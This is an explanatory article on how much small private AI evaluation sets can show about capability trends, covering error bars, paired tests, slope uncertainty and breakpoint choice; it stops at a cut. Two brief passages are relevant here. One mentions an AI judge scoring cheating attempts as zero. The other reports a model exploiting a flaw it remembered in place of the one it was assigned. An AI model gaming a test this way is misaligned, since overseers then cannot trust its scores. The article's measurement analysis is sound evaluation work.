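# What Small Internal Evaluation Sets Can and Cannot Say About AI Capability Trends

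## What is an internal evaluation set, and how is a trend read from it?

An internal evaluation set is a fixed list of test questions or tasks that an AI developer keeps private and gives to successive models. The scores show what each model can do, and plotting them against release dates shows how fast the developer's models are improving. Developers now publish claims about this speed, for example that a new model lies above the old trend or that progress has sped up. Many of the sets behind these claims hold a few hundred questions, and some hold a few dozen tasks. It is not obvious that sets this small can support such claims.

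### Items, graders and harnesses

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on the common practice of large AI developers by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, defines evaluations as "structured tests of model capabilities in a given domain". Each test is made up of items, and an item is one question or task with a rule for scoring the answer. An evaluation set is a fixed list of items given to several models. A group of sets or longer tasks that a developer reports together is usually called a suite.

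A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company created the items in TroubleshootingBench, a set about laboratory biology. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had personally used in the lab. They then added mistakes, such as a wrong way of homogenising a sample, and described the failed result. The model has to find the mistake. The set has 156 items, with three questions on each of 52 procedures.

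The grader decides whether an answer is right. It can be a program, a person or, increasingly, another AI model. In another OpenAI set, Sandbox Bench, the model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of text, which a program can check. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, outside experts rated plans that participants had written with a model's help. In OpenAI's test of whether a model can train a smaller one, an AI judge looks for cheating and gives zero to any attempt where it finds some.

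The harness is everything else around the model during the test: the software that runs it, the prompts, the tools it may use, and its budget of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). The harness can change a model's results considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, made a piece of low-level code run 190 times faster in the standard harness and 427 times faster in an experimental one.

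A score is usually the percentage of items that the grader marks right, which is also the easiest kind of score to reason about. Some tasks use other scales, such as the speed-up just mentioned. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which corresponds to 32 bugs. One more bug marked right would have raised the score to 80.5%.

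### Why the sets are private, and why they stay small

The most common reason to keep an evaluation set private is leakage. Models learn from internet text, which may include published questions or their answers. ExploitBench, a public set, tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra got full marks, but OpenAI suspects the result is inflated. On one item, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. To address this, OpenAI made a private version using only flaws that came to light after the model's training data ended.

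Other sets are private because they contain a company's private work. The 41 research bugs come from OpenAI's own experiments, and KernelGen 1P has models write code for the company's own hardware. Some sets are also kept private because publishing them could be dangerous. All but one of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench involve a previously unknown flaw, so OpenAI withheld the names of the affected software while it reported the flaws. The problem is worse for a virology set, because a good question about making a pathogen itself reveals a little about how to make one.

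Secrecy has a price, which is that nobody outside can look at the items and judge whether they are any good.

These sets are small because their items take a lot of expert time to produce. Each TroubleshootingBench question needs a specialist who has done the procedure to write it and independent experts to review it. OpenAI also had 12 other scientists with doctorates take the test to measure human performance. Research bugs are even scarcer. Each of the 41 took experienced researchers hours or days to solve, and a company can add more only when its own experiments run into instructive problems.

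Long items also cost money to run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, describes a task in which the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble properly. Each attempt allows up to 24 hours of working time, a high-end graphics processor and two million tokens. Anthropic ran eight attempts under each of five conditions, so testing one model on this one task took 40 attempts and up to 960 hours of processor time. The Frontier Model Forum notes more generally that automated question sets are quick to run but give limited insight, while tests that involve experts probe deeper and take longer.

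So 156, 41 and 22 items are ordinary sizes for current private sets, but some cards omit the size. OpenAI's card gives none for KernelGen 1P, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gives none for "Internal suite 2", on which three successive models scored 0.604, 0.612 and 0.65. The Anthropic card refers readers to an earlier card for descriptions of the tasks. From the scores alone, a reader cannot tell whether the rise from 0.612 to 0.65 reflects two more successes or several dozen.

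### From items to a trend line

To publish a trend from an internal evaluation set, the developer first writes the items and fixes the list. It runs each model on the list in a harness, often several times because a model's answers may vary between runs. The grader marks the answers. The developer averages the marks into one score per model, plots the scores against release dates, and fits a straight line through the points. To find out whether progress has sped up or slowed down, it then splits the series at some date, fits a line to each part, and compares the slopes.

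The slope is the gain in score per year along the line. The standard way to fit it is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If model $i$ came out at time $t_i$ with score $s_i$, and $\bar t$ and $\bar s$ are the averages, the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}.$$

Under this formula, a model's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the middle of the period, so the oldest and newest models affect it most. The newest model is generally the one the developer wants to make a claim about.

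Practice varies at several of these steps. Many developers' charts show only frontier models, those that scored higher than every earlier model in the series. The vertical axis is not always a percentage. Anthropic plots an index that it computes from many sets at once. OpenAI also has such an index, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as the "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". The independent evaluator METR plots the length of task that a model can finish.

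Suppose a developer writes 300 items and, without changing them, gives them to eight successive models over 21 months, one every three months.

| Model | Month of release | Items solved (of 300) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 30% |
| 2 | 3 | 99 | 33% |
| 3 | 6 | 117 | 39% |
| 4 | 9 | 123 | 41% |
| 5 | 12 | 138 | 46% |
| 6 | 15 | 159 | 53% |
| 7 | 18 | 168 | 56% |
| 8 | 21 | 195 | 65% |

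Every model beats the one before it, so all eight are frontier models. The line through all of them rises by 19.4 percentage points a year. If the series is split at Model 5, with that model counted in both parts, the slope is 16 points a year for Models 1 to 5 and 24 for Models 5 to 8. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, and any ratio above 1 means acceleration. Here the ratio is 1.5, so the rate of progress on this chart has risen by half.

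### Three claims of rising difficulty

A reader could make three claims from the table: that Model 8 is better than Model 7, that scores rise by about 19 points a year, and that the rise has become faster. Each claim needs more support from the data than the one before.

Comparing two models requires only their scores on the same items. Even a tiny set can settle the comparison if the gap is wide. On the 22 challenges of Sandbox Bench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ten and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one, a difference that is hard to attribute to luck. Estimating a rate of improvement requires scores from several models and their release dates. It also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement at 30% as at 60%, which depends on how many easy and hard items the set happens to contain. Estimating a change in that rate means dividing one uncertain slope by another. Each slope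 comes from only part of the series, and the result depends on where the analyst splits it.

The table shows how much more fragile the last claim is. Suppose Model 8 had solved 180 items instead of 195. It would still beat Model 7, which solved 168, and the overall slope would fall only slightly, from 19.4 to 17.7 points a year. But the later slope would fall from 24 to 18, and the slope ratio from 1.5 to about 1.1. Losing fifteen correct answers from one model, a twentieth of the list, would therefore reduce the apparent speed-up in progress from a half to about a tenth.

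All three claims appear in real documents, sometimes within a few lines of each other. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 to be statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5 on its index and above the historical trend line, and it found no sign of a further change in slope.

### Who relies on the trend

Developers use internal evaluations most directly in applying their own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum lists six companies with such a policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each policy names capabilities that would be too dangerous without safeguards, and the company uses evaluations to help decide whether a model has them. A simple comparison is often enough for that decision. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than an older model the company already considers safe, the company can reasonably stop there.

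OpenAI's policy defines capability levels, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many tests by the level they help to judge. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score on the 41 bugs was still below the company's provisional mark for "High" ability at AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that its successor had reached that level by November. A company whose models are nearing a level wants to know the slope of their scores, because it gives some idea of how long the company has to prepare.

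Anthropic's policy goes further and relies on the hardest of the three claims. One of its thresholds is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling, due to AI doing the research. Anthropic uses the overall trend to rule this out, reasoning that if capabilities in general are not accelerating, AI cannot be accelerating them. The logic is sound, but it requires a measurement precise enough to detect a doubling, and a noisy chart with no visible bend rules out very little. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness, describing the study of trends as "highly noisy and backward-looking". It relies on trends partly because its newest models had passed most of the fixed tests that used to show they were below the threshold.

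Regulators have a legal interest in capability trends. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework, with its own capability thresholds, for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside forecasters can extend a published trend line to estimate when models will reach some ability, and investors can use it to guess whether the next model will be worth its cost. Forecasters and investors are worse placed than the developer to interpret the trend because they seldom see the test items behind it.

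### What can go wrong

The 300 items are only a sample of those the developer could have written, and a different 300 would have given somewhat different scores, which is called sampling error. Eight models give only an imprecise estimate of the slope, and the four in the later part give an even less precise one. A developer that drops or replaces items, sets or models after seeing the results can distort the trend line, intentionally or not. Later models' scores can also rise or fall because of a new harness or grader drift, which is a change over time in how the same answer would be scored. Once the best models solve nearly every item, the set is saturated, and the line flattens even if the models are still improving quickly. Even a perfectly measured rise on the 300 items may not match the rise in what the models can do in real work.

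## How large is the sampling error with a few hundred items?

If a model solves about half of 300 items, the 95% interval from sampling error is its score plus or minus 5.7 points. Four of the seven score differences between successive models in the table above are smaller than 5.7 points.

Few publications give such intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. The usual guide to calculating the intervals properly is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), by a researcher at Anthropic.

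### The population behind the items

Calculating the error requires an assumption about where the items came from. Miller treats them as random draws from a "super-population", an imaginary, endless supply of questions of the same kind. The model's score on the 300 items estimates the true score it would have on the whole super-population.

Evaluation items are not really drawn at random. For example, no list exists of all the research bugs that OpenAI could have included in its set of 41. For a hand-picked set, the standard error describes how much the score would change if the same people collected another 41 bugs in the same way. It does not account for bias in how they collect. If the researchers seldom record data-processing bugs, for example, a second set would also have few of them, and both scores would be off in the same direction. The standard error for hand-picked items is therefore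 best read as a minimum estimate of the error in the score.

An evaluator can avoid the assumption by making claims only about the questions in the set. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly those questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Benchmark accuracy has a narrower interval because only the model's answers can vary. It is the right measure when the particular items matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. But a claim that models are getting better at research or biology is about the wider ability, so it needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

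### The error in one score

Suppose a model would solve a share $p$ of all the items in the population. Give it 1 for each item it solves and 0 for each it fails. The average mark is $p$, and the variance of a mark (its average squared distance from the average) is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2$, which simplifies to $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent items add up, so the total over $n$ items has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

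$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Since the true value of $p$ is unknown, the analyst uses the observed score instead. For 300 items and a score of 50%, the standard error is 2.9 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±5.7 points. At a score of 90%, the interval is ±3.4 points. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many items.

The error is large on the smaller sets described earlier. GPT-6 Astra's score of 32 out of 41 bugs has an interval of about ±13 points, so the same model could plausibly have scored from 65% to 91% on another 41 bugs of the same kind.

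### The gap between two models

If two models had each been tested on a separate set of 300 items, the errors in their scores would be independent, so the variances of those errors would add. With both scores at 50%, the interval on the gap between them would be ±8 points, 1.41 times as wide as the interval on one score.

Developers normally give both models the same items, though, and models tend to find the same items hard. An unluckily difficult set pulls both scores down together and leaves the gap between them mostly intact. A paired comparison takes this into account. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' marks across items, then

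$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B.$$

If two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the gap between them has the same standard error as a single score. Accounting for this correlation narrows the gap's interval from ±8 points to ±5.7 with the same items.

In practice, the calculation uses counts of the items on which the two models disagree. For example, Models 7 and 8 from the table in the previous section solved 168 and 195 of the 300 items. Suppose Model 8 solved 50 items that Model 7 failed, and failed 23 that Model 7 solved. The other 227 items don't affect the gap, because both models solved them or both failed. The gap is then 9 points, with an interval of ±5.5.

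The same counting explains why even the 22 challenges of Sandbox Bench were enough to separate GPT-6 Astra, with ten successes, from GPT-5.6 Sol, with one. Counting each challenge as a pass or a fail, the challenges that only one model solved split 9 to 0 in Astra's favor if Astra also solved Sol's one challenge, and 10 to 1 if it didn't. If the models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 0 would occur about once in 256 tries, and one at least as lopsided as 10 to 1 about once in 85.

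This table gives 95% intervals, in percentage points, for several set sizes. Both gap columns assume scores near 50%, and the row for 41 items is approximate.

| Items | One model at 50% | One model at 90% | Gap, models treated as independent | Gap, paired, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | ±15.3 | ±9.2 | ±21.6 | ±15.3 |
| 156 | ±7.8 | ±4.7 | ±11.1 | ±7.8 |
| 300 | ±5.7 | ±3.4 | ±8.0 | ±5.7 |
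| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 | ±4.4 | ±3.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many public benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired gap is usually about equal to the standard error of one model's score, as a correlation of 0.5 would imply. A proper paired comparison requires item-by-item results, which developers of private sets rarely publish. Without them, a reader can still use Wang's rule to estimate the interval on the gap from a model's score and the number of items.

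By that rule, three of the seven changes between successive models in the earlier table are distinguishable from zero (the rises of 6, 7 and 9 points). Without pairing, only the 9-point rise is.

### Related items

All of this assumes that the items are independent, but items often come in groups. A model that misinterprets a reading passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong, so five questions about one passage carry less information than five unrelated ones.

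For groups of equal size $m$, with correlation $r$ between marks in the same group, the variance of the score grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)r$. With 300 items in 60 groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the items give as much information as about 136 independent ones. For a score of 50%, the interval widens from ±5.7 points to ±8.4.

Miller gives a more general formula that uses the observed marks and allows for groups of any size. On DROP, a public test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the uncorrected one. On MGSM, which contains the same school mathematics problems in several languages, it was almost twice as large. On RACE-H, the correction added only a tenth. The effect depends on how alike the items in a group are, so an evaluator has to measure it.

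OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench groups its questions, with three on each of 52 laboratory procedures. If the correlation within a procedure were 0.3, its 156 items would give about as much information as 98 independent ones, and the 95% interval around a score of 50% would be ±9.9 points instead of ±7.8. Other evaluations may have groups that outsiders can't see and so can't correct for, such as several bugs from one experiment or a fifth of the questions written by one specialist.

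### Repeated runs

The variance of a score comes partly from which items are in the set and partly from randomness in the model's answers between runs. Averaging the score over several runs reduces only the second part.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary when a model repeats the same tasks. It ran three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark, using two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. It repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. One model's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%.

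Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, partly because the order of parallel computations still affects the output. Miller advises against using this setting to reduce variation. At temperature zero, a model tends to always solve the items it usually solved before and always fail those it usually failed, so scores differ more between items. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that averaging repeated runs cannot remove.

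Averaging over repeated runs helps more when answer randomness makes up a larger share of the variance. If the model's chance of solving an item is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in another of Miller's examples, that share is two thirds. Ten runs on 300 items would then narrow the interval at 50% accuracy from ±5.7 points to ±3.6, and unlimited runs could not get it below ±3.3. With the distribution that Wang found to fit real benchmarks, the share is half, which raises that minimum to ±4.0.

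Averaging over repeated runs helps much more with a paired gap. When the same items are hard for both models, pairing cancels most of the error that comes from the choice of items. The remaining error is mostly randomness in the answers, which averaging can reduce. For HumanEval, a public programming test with 164 questions, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Extra runs can therefore be a good substitute for extra items when a developer with a small private set wants to know which of two similar models is better.

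Anthropic used the 45 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would take an engineer more than an hour, and set a threshold of 22.5 tasks solved on average over ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 21, according to Anthropic's cards for the two models. Assuming Miller's even spread of difficulty, randomness in the answers alone leaves an uncertainty of about ±1.7 tasks after ten runs, which is more than either model's distance from the threshold. If the 45 tasks are treated as a sample of all such tasks, the uncertainty is about ±4.2 tasks. Anthropic described the two models' performance as similar, and 45 tasks are too few to support a stronger claim.

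### How many items are enough?

Before commissioning items for an evaluation set, a developer needs to know the set's power, the probability that it will detect a true gap of a given size. A set of 300 items with a paired interval of ±5.7 points will detect a true gap of 5.7 points only about half the time, because sampling error is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to enlarge it. The true gap has to be at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 8 points, for the set to detect it 80% of the time, which is the usual standard. Only the last of the seven steps in the earlier table is that large.

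In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap four times out of five takes 969 questions, and therefore recommends at least 1,000 for a new evaluation. The example mistakenly gives the variance of the paired difference as 1/9, but the stated correlation of 0.5 makes it 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. It also assumes that randomness in the answers has been eliminated. With single runs marked right or wrong, scores near 50% and Wang's typical correlation, the requirement is about 2,200. A few hundred items fall well short of this, so gaps of 2 or 3 points on such sets are uninformative unless the developer has averaged many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 programming tasks takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement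 about 36.

Comparing more models raises the chance of a false alarm. Seven independent comparisons between equally good models, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce at least one about 30% of the time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark, and corrected for making 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

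Defenders of very small sets can argue that one success on a hard task may be stronger evidence than fifty correct multiple-choice answers, because nobody produces a working software exploit by guessing. Wang accepts this for a first success, since no one would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. But while success is that unlikely, most tests end in failure and provide almost no information. The usual sampling error applies again once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, as they do on any set a developer can use to plot a trend.

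### When the usual interval fails

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few items or the score is near 0% or 100%. If a model solves 48 of 50 items, its score is 96% with a standard error of 2.8 points, so the interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%. If it solves all 50, the interval has zero width, as though the score were certain.

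Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals miss. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They then calculated intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and it did worse on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores thousands of times, failed in much the same way.

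They recommend two replacements for the usual formula when computing an interval for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that could reasonably have produced the observed score, given the standard error that accuracy would imply. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and updates on the results. After $k$ successes in $n$ items, it is the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. For 48 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 86.5% to 98.9% and the Bayesian one from 86.5% to 98.8%. Both stay below 100%, and both start about four points lower than the interval from the usual formula.

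Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods designed for clustered items and for paired models were reliable in those cases when there were few items. Arawjo later ran simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items and agrees that the bootstrap is unsafe at that size, but found that Bowyer and colleagues' paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's resulting software chooses a method based on the size and type of the data, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

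The usual formula works well enough when its assumptions hold. Bowyer and colleagues concede this, but they point out that no fixed number of items guarantees that they hold, and that the better methods are equally easy to use. For the sets discussed here, the choice of method matters when scores are near 0% or 100%. For a score of 150 out of 300, the Wilson interval is ±5.6 points, practically the same as the usual ±5.7. At that size, ignoring clustering or omitting a paired analysis distorts the interval far more than assuming a bell curve does.

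### A worked case: "Internal suite 2"

Anthropic's table gives the three scores on "Internal suite 2", 0.604, 0.612 and 0.65, without error bars. Suppose each score were the share of independent items solved in a single run. Each model would have had to attempt about 1,250 items for an unpaired 95% interval on the last gap, 3.8 points, to exclude zero. If both models attempted the same items and their results had a correlation of 0.5, about 630 items would be enough. The earlier gap of 0.8 points would require more than 25,000 items per model without pairing.

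Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the real suite as a collection of machine-learning and alignment research tasks, many of them scaled-down versions of projects its researchers had worked on. Every task allows partial credit, and the suite's score is an average that gives more weight to tasks Anthropic considers better made or more relevant to its research. Neither that card nor the one for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the number of tasks.

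Partial credit lowers the required number of tasks, because marks between 0 and 1 vary less than marks of exactly 0 or 1. If task scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of the roughly 0.48 for pass-or-fail marks, about 490 tasks would be enough for the unpaired comparison. Unequal weights raise the required number, because a few heavily weighted tasks can dominate the average. Anthropic ran each of its automated research evaluations 30 times. Averaging the runs would remove most of the randomness in the answers, but for most of these evaluations Anthropic reports the best run, and the standard error of an average does not apply to a maximum.

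The suite could well hold only a few dozen tasks, as is usual for hand-made ones. Suppose it holds 30 equally weighted tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the correlation between the two models were 0.5, the interval on the gap would be ±10.7 points. Averaging over many runs could raise the correlation much higher, perhaps to 0.9. The interval would then be ±4.8 points, still too wide to distinguish a rise of 3.8 points from no rise.

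## How many models does it take to know a slope, or a change in slope?

A trend has two sample sizes, the number of items and the number of models. Adding items makes each score more precise, but a line fitted to eight models still has only eight points. Models also differ for reasons unrelated to the choice of items, so the number of models limits how precisely we can estimate the slope.

### What more items can fix

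Part of each score's distance from the trend line is sampling error. Models tested on the same items share some of this error, which moves the whole line up or down without tilting it, so only the unshared part affects the slope. The rest of the distance is the model's own departure from the trend, which may arise, for example, because the developer trained it with unusually large resources or released it early. Adding items to the set would not reduce this departure.

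Suppose scores on a 300-item set scatter by 3 points about their trend line. Near 50%, the sampling error of one score is 2.9 points. At the typical correlation of 0.5 between models, the part of this error that models don't share is about 2.0 points. Variances add, so the models' own departures from the line account for the other 2.2 points ($2.0^2 + 2.2^2 \approx 3^2$). Adding items could reduce the scatter only to about 2.2 points.

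Most of the error in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is shared across models. *TasteVal* tested how well models design machine-learning experiments by comparing the computing time they needed with that of human experts, on only eight tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results vary greatly between tasks. But a different choice of tasks would move most models up or down together, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's figure.

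METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. One of the measure's creators, writing for METR (2026), likewise considers the long-run slope more important than any single model's horizon.

A single model can be far from the trend line. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated models' time horizons without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of open-ended optimisation tasks, and the model seems to be particularly good at such tasks in general. Adding more of them would make the estimate of this strength more precise but would not bring the model closer to the trend line.

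### The error in a slope

If $s$ is the typical distance of the scores from the line, the standard error of the slope is

$$\mathrm{SE}_b = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}.$$

The denominator grows with the number of models and with how far apart in time they are. For example, suppose eight models are released three months apart, and their scores scatter by 3 points about a line that rises 20 points a year. Their release dates lie 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 years on either side of the average date. The eight squared distances add up to 2.625, whose square root is 1.62, so the standard error of the slope is 3 / 1.62, or about 1.9 points a year.

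The last three models alone give a far less precise estimate. The first and third are each a quarter of a year from the middle one, so the squared distances add up to only 0.125 and the standard error is 8.5 points a year. The 95% interval for a slope of 20 then runs from about 3 to 37. This assumes that the analyst knows the 3-point scatter from the longer series. If the scatter had to be estimated from the three models themselves, the interval would be wide enough to include a steep decline.

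With unlimited items, the standard error for the eight models would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. Testing sixteen models in the same 21 months would reduce it by about as much, provided the extra models were not minor updates that shared their predecessors' quirks. Spacing the original eight models six months apart would halve the standard error from 1.9 to 0.9, but the developer would have to wait twice as long.

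### Detecting a doubling

Suppose the true rate doubles from 20 to 40 points a year after the fifth model, and an analyst fits separate lines to the first five models and the last three. The standard errors of the two slopes are 3.8 and 8.5. The errors are independent, so the difference between the slopes has a standard error of $\sqrt{3.8^2 + 8.5^2}$, or 9.3. The true difference of 20 is 2.15 times that, so the analyst would find it statistically significant about six times in ten. If the analyst also had to estimate the scatter from these eight models, the chance would be below four in ten. Finding no significant change in such a series therefore does not rule out a doubling.

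It is also possible to find an acceleration that didn't happen. If the rate stayed at 20 points a year throughout, the later slope would still come out at least one and a half times the earlier one about one time in six. The invented table in the first section had slopes of 16 and 24 points a year, a ratio of 1.5. Its scores lie unusually close to their line, scattered by only 1.8 points, but the standard error of the difference in slopes is still 4.7 points a year, so the difference of 8 is not significant.

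Waiting for more models helps a great deal when the change in slope is large. A fourth model after the doubling would raise the chance of detecting it from 58% to 86%, and a fifth would raise it to 96%. If the slope rises by only half, from 20 to 30 points a year, the chance of detection cannot exceed about 75%, however many models follow, because five models before the change leave the earlier slope too uncertain.

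### From slopes to dates

The time to reach a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the slope. This table uses the same example, with a threshold 30 points above the current score.

| Models used | Standard error of slope | 95% interval for slope | Time to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1.9 | 16 to 24 | 1.3 to 1.8 years |
| First five | 3.8 | 13 to 27 | 1.1 to 2.4 years |
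| Last three | 8.5 | 3 to 37 | 10 months to nearly 9 years |

All three rows have the same central estimate of a year and a half. The ranges are lopsided because dividing by a slope close to zero gives a very long time.

Errors in the current score matter less than errors in the slope. When METR introduced the time horizon, it argued that the steepness of the trend makes forecast dates fairly robust to errors in the level. In the example, misjudging the current score by 3 points moves the date by less than two months. An error in the slope matters more the further away the threshold is, since doubling the distance doubles the range of dates.

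The choice of period can have a large effect for the same reason. In METR's original trend, horizons doubled every seven months, while *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months from recent models, including a fit to 2025 models alone. A horizon five doublings away would take nearly three years to reach at the first rate and less than a year and a half at the second.

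All these ranges assume a straight-line trend, which is hard to establish from only a few models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curve shapes to METR's results, and all four fitted about equally well. With steady exponential growth, models reach a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 (a 95% interval). With a curve that steepens, they reach it between July 2028 and March 2032, and with one that levels off, they almost never reach it.

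*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compared METR's exponential curve with one that levels off. The two curves gave similar projections until about July 2026, after which the second predicted a plateau. So far the plateau has not appeared. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released since then, outperformed every earlier model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests.

### Choosing the breakpoint after looking

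An analyst who looks at the chart before splitting it can pick the date that makes the later part look steepest, and random scatter alone often produces such a date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) simulated models that improved at a steady rate, used a program to find the best-fitting breakpoint, and counted an acceleration whenever the slope ratio passed a set threshold. This method found a false acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period.

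The same program detected a real doubling within two or three months under moderate noise, so Ho and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. But their simulations had dozens of models a year, many more than a single developer releases.

A fair test for a change in slope has to account for the search for its date. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and kept the one that improved the fit most. They then simulated 3,000 series with no break, based on the real data's scatter around a single line, and ran the same search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand produced a break as strong as the one found in the real data, which fell in December 2025. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards. The 95% interval for the later doubling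 time is 1.7 to 5.0 months if the search is repeated for each resample of the data, and 2.3 to 4.8 months if the break date is held fixed.

This is good evidence of acceleration from 17 models and eight tasks, but only on one measure. From the same runs, Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated how good each model's final result was, regardless of the computing time it took. That measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break. An analyst who saw both measures and reported only the one that accelerated would make the same mistake as one who picks the breakpoint by eye.

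The research group Epoch AI looked for a change in slope in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It tried 5,000 possible break dates on data from 17 frontier models released up to December 2025. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when the slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15, a ratio of 1.85. Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. This supports an acceleration, but the slope may have risen by only about a third or may have tripled. The only alternative Epoch AI tested was a straight line, so a smooth curve might have fitted just as well.

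### Plotting only frontier models

Charting only record-setting models favours those with lucky scores, and the effect grows when releases become more frequent. Suppose a developer goes from releasing one model a quarter to releasing four equally capable ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the four scores will average about 3 points above the models' true level. If the switch happens in the later part of the series, the frontier rises by about 3 points even though the models have not improved.

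Frontier charts also leave out periods of little progress. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted a line to the frontier models on its index since September 2024. The latest of these is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in July and scored 161.1 and 161.6. Neither set a record, so neither affects the line, and by mid-August the line had risen past 164.

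According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's chart has a related problem because METR adds only models it expects to advance the frontier.

An analyst can avoid most of this by deciding in advance which releases to include, such as all of a developer's main models. Jaffe and Sherburn kept GPT-5.4 in their trend even though it scored below GPT-5.2.

### A jump or a new slope

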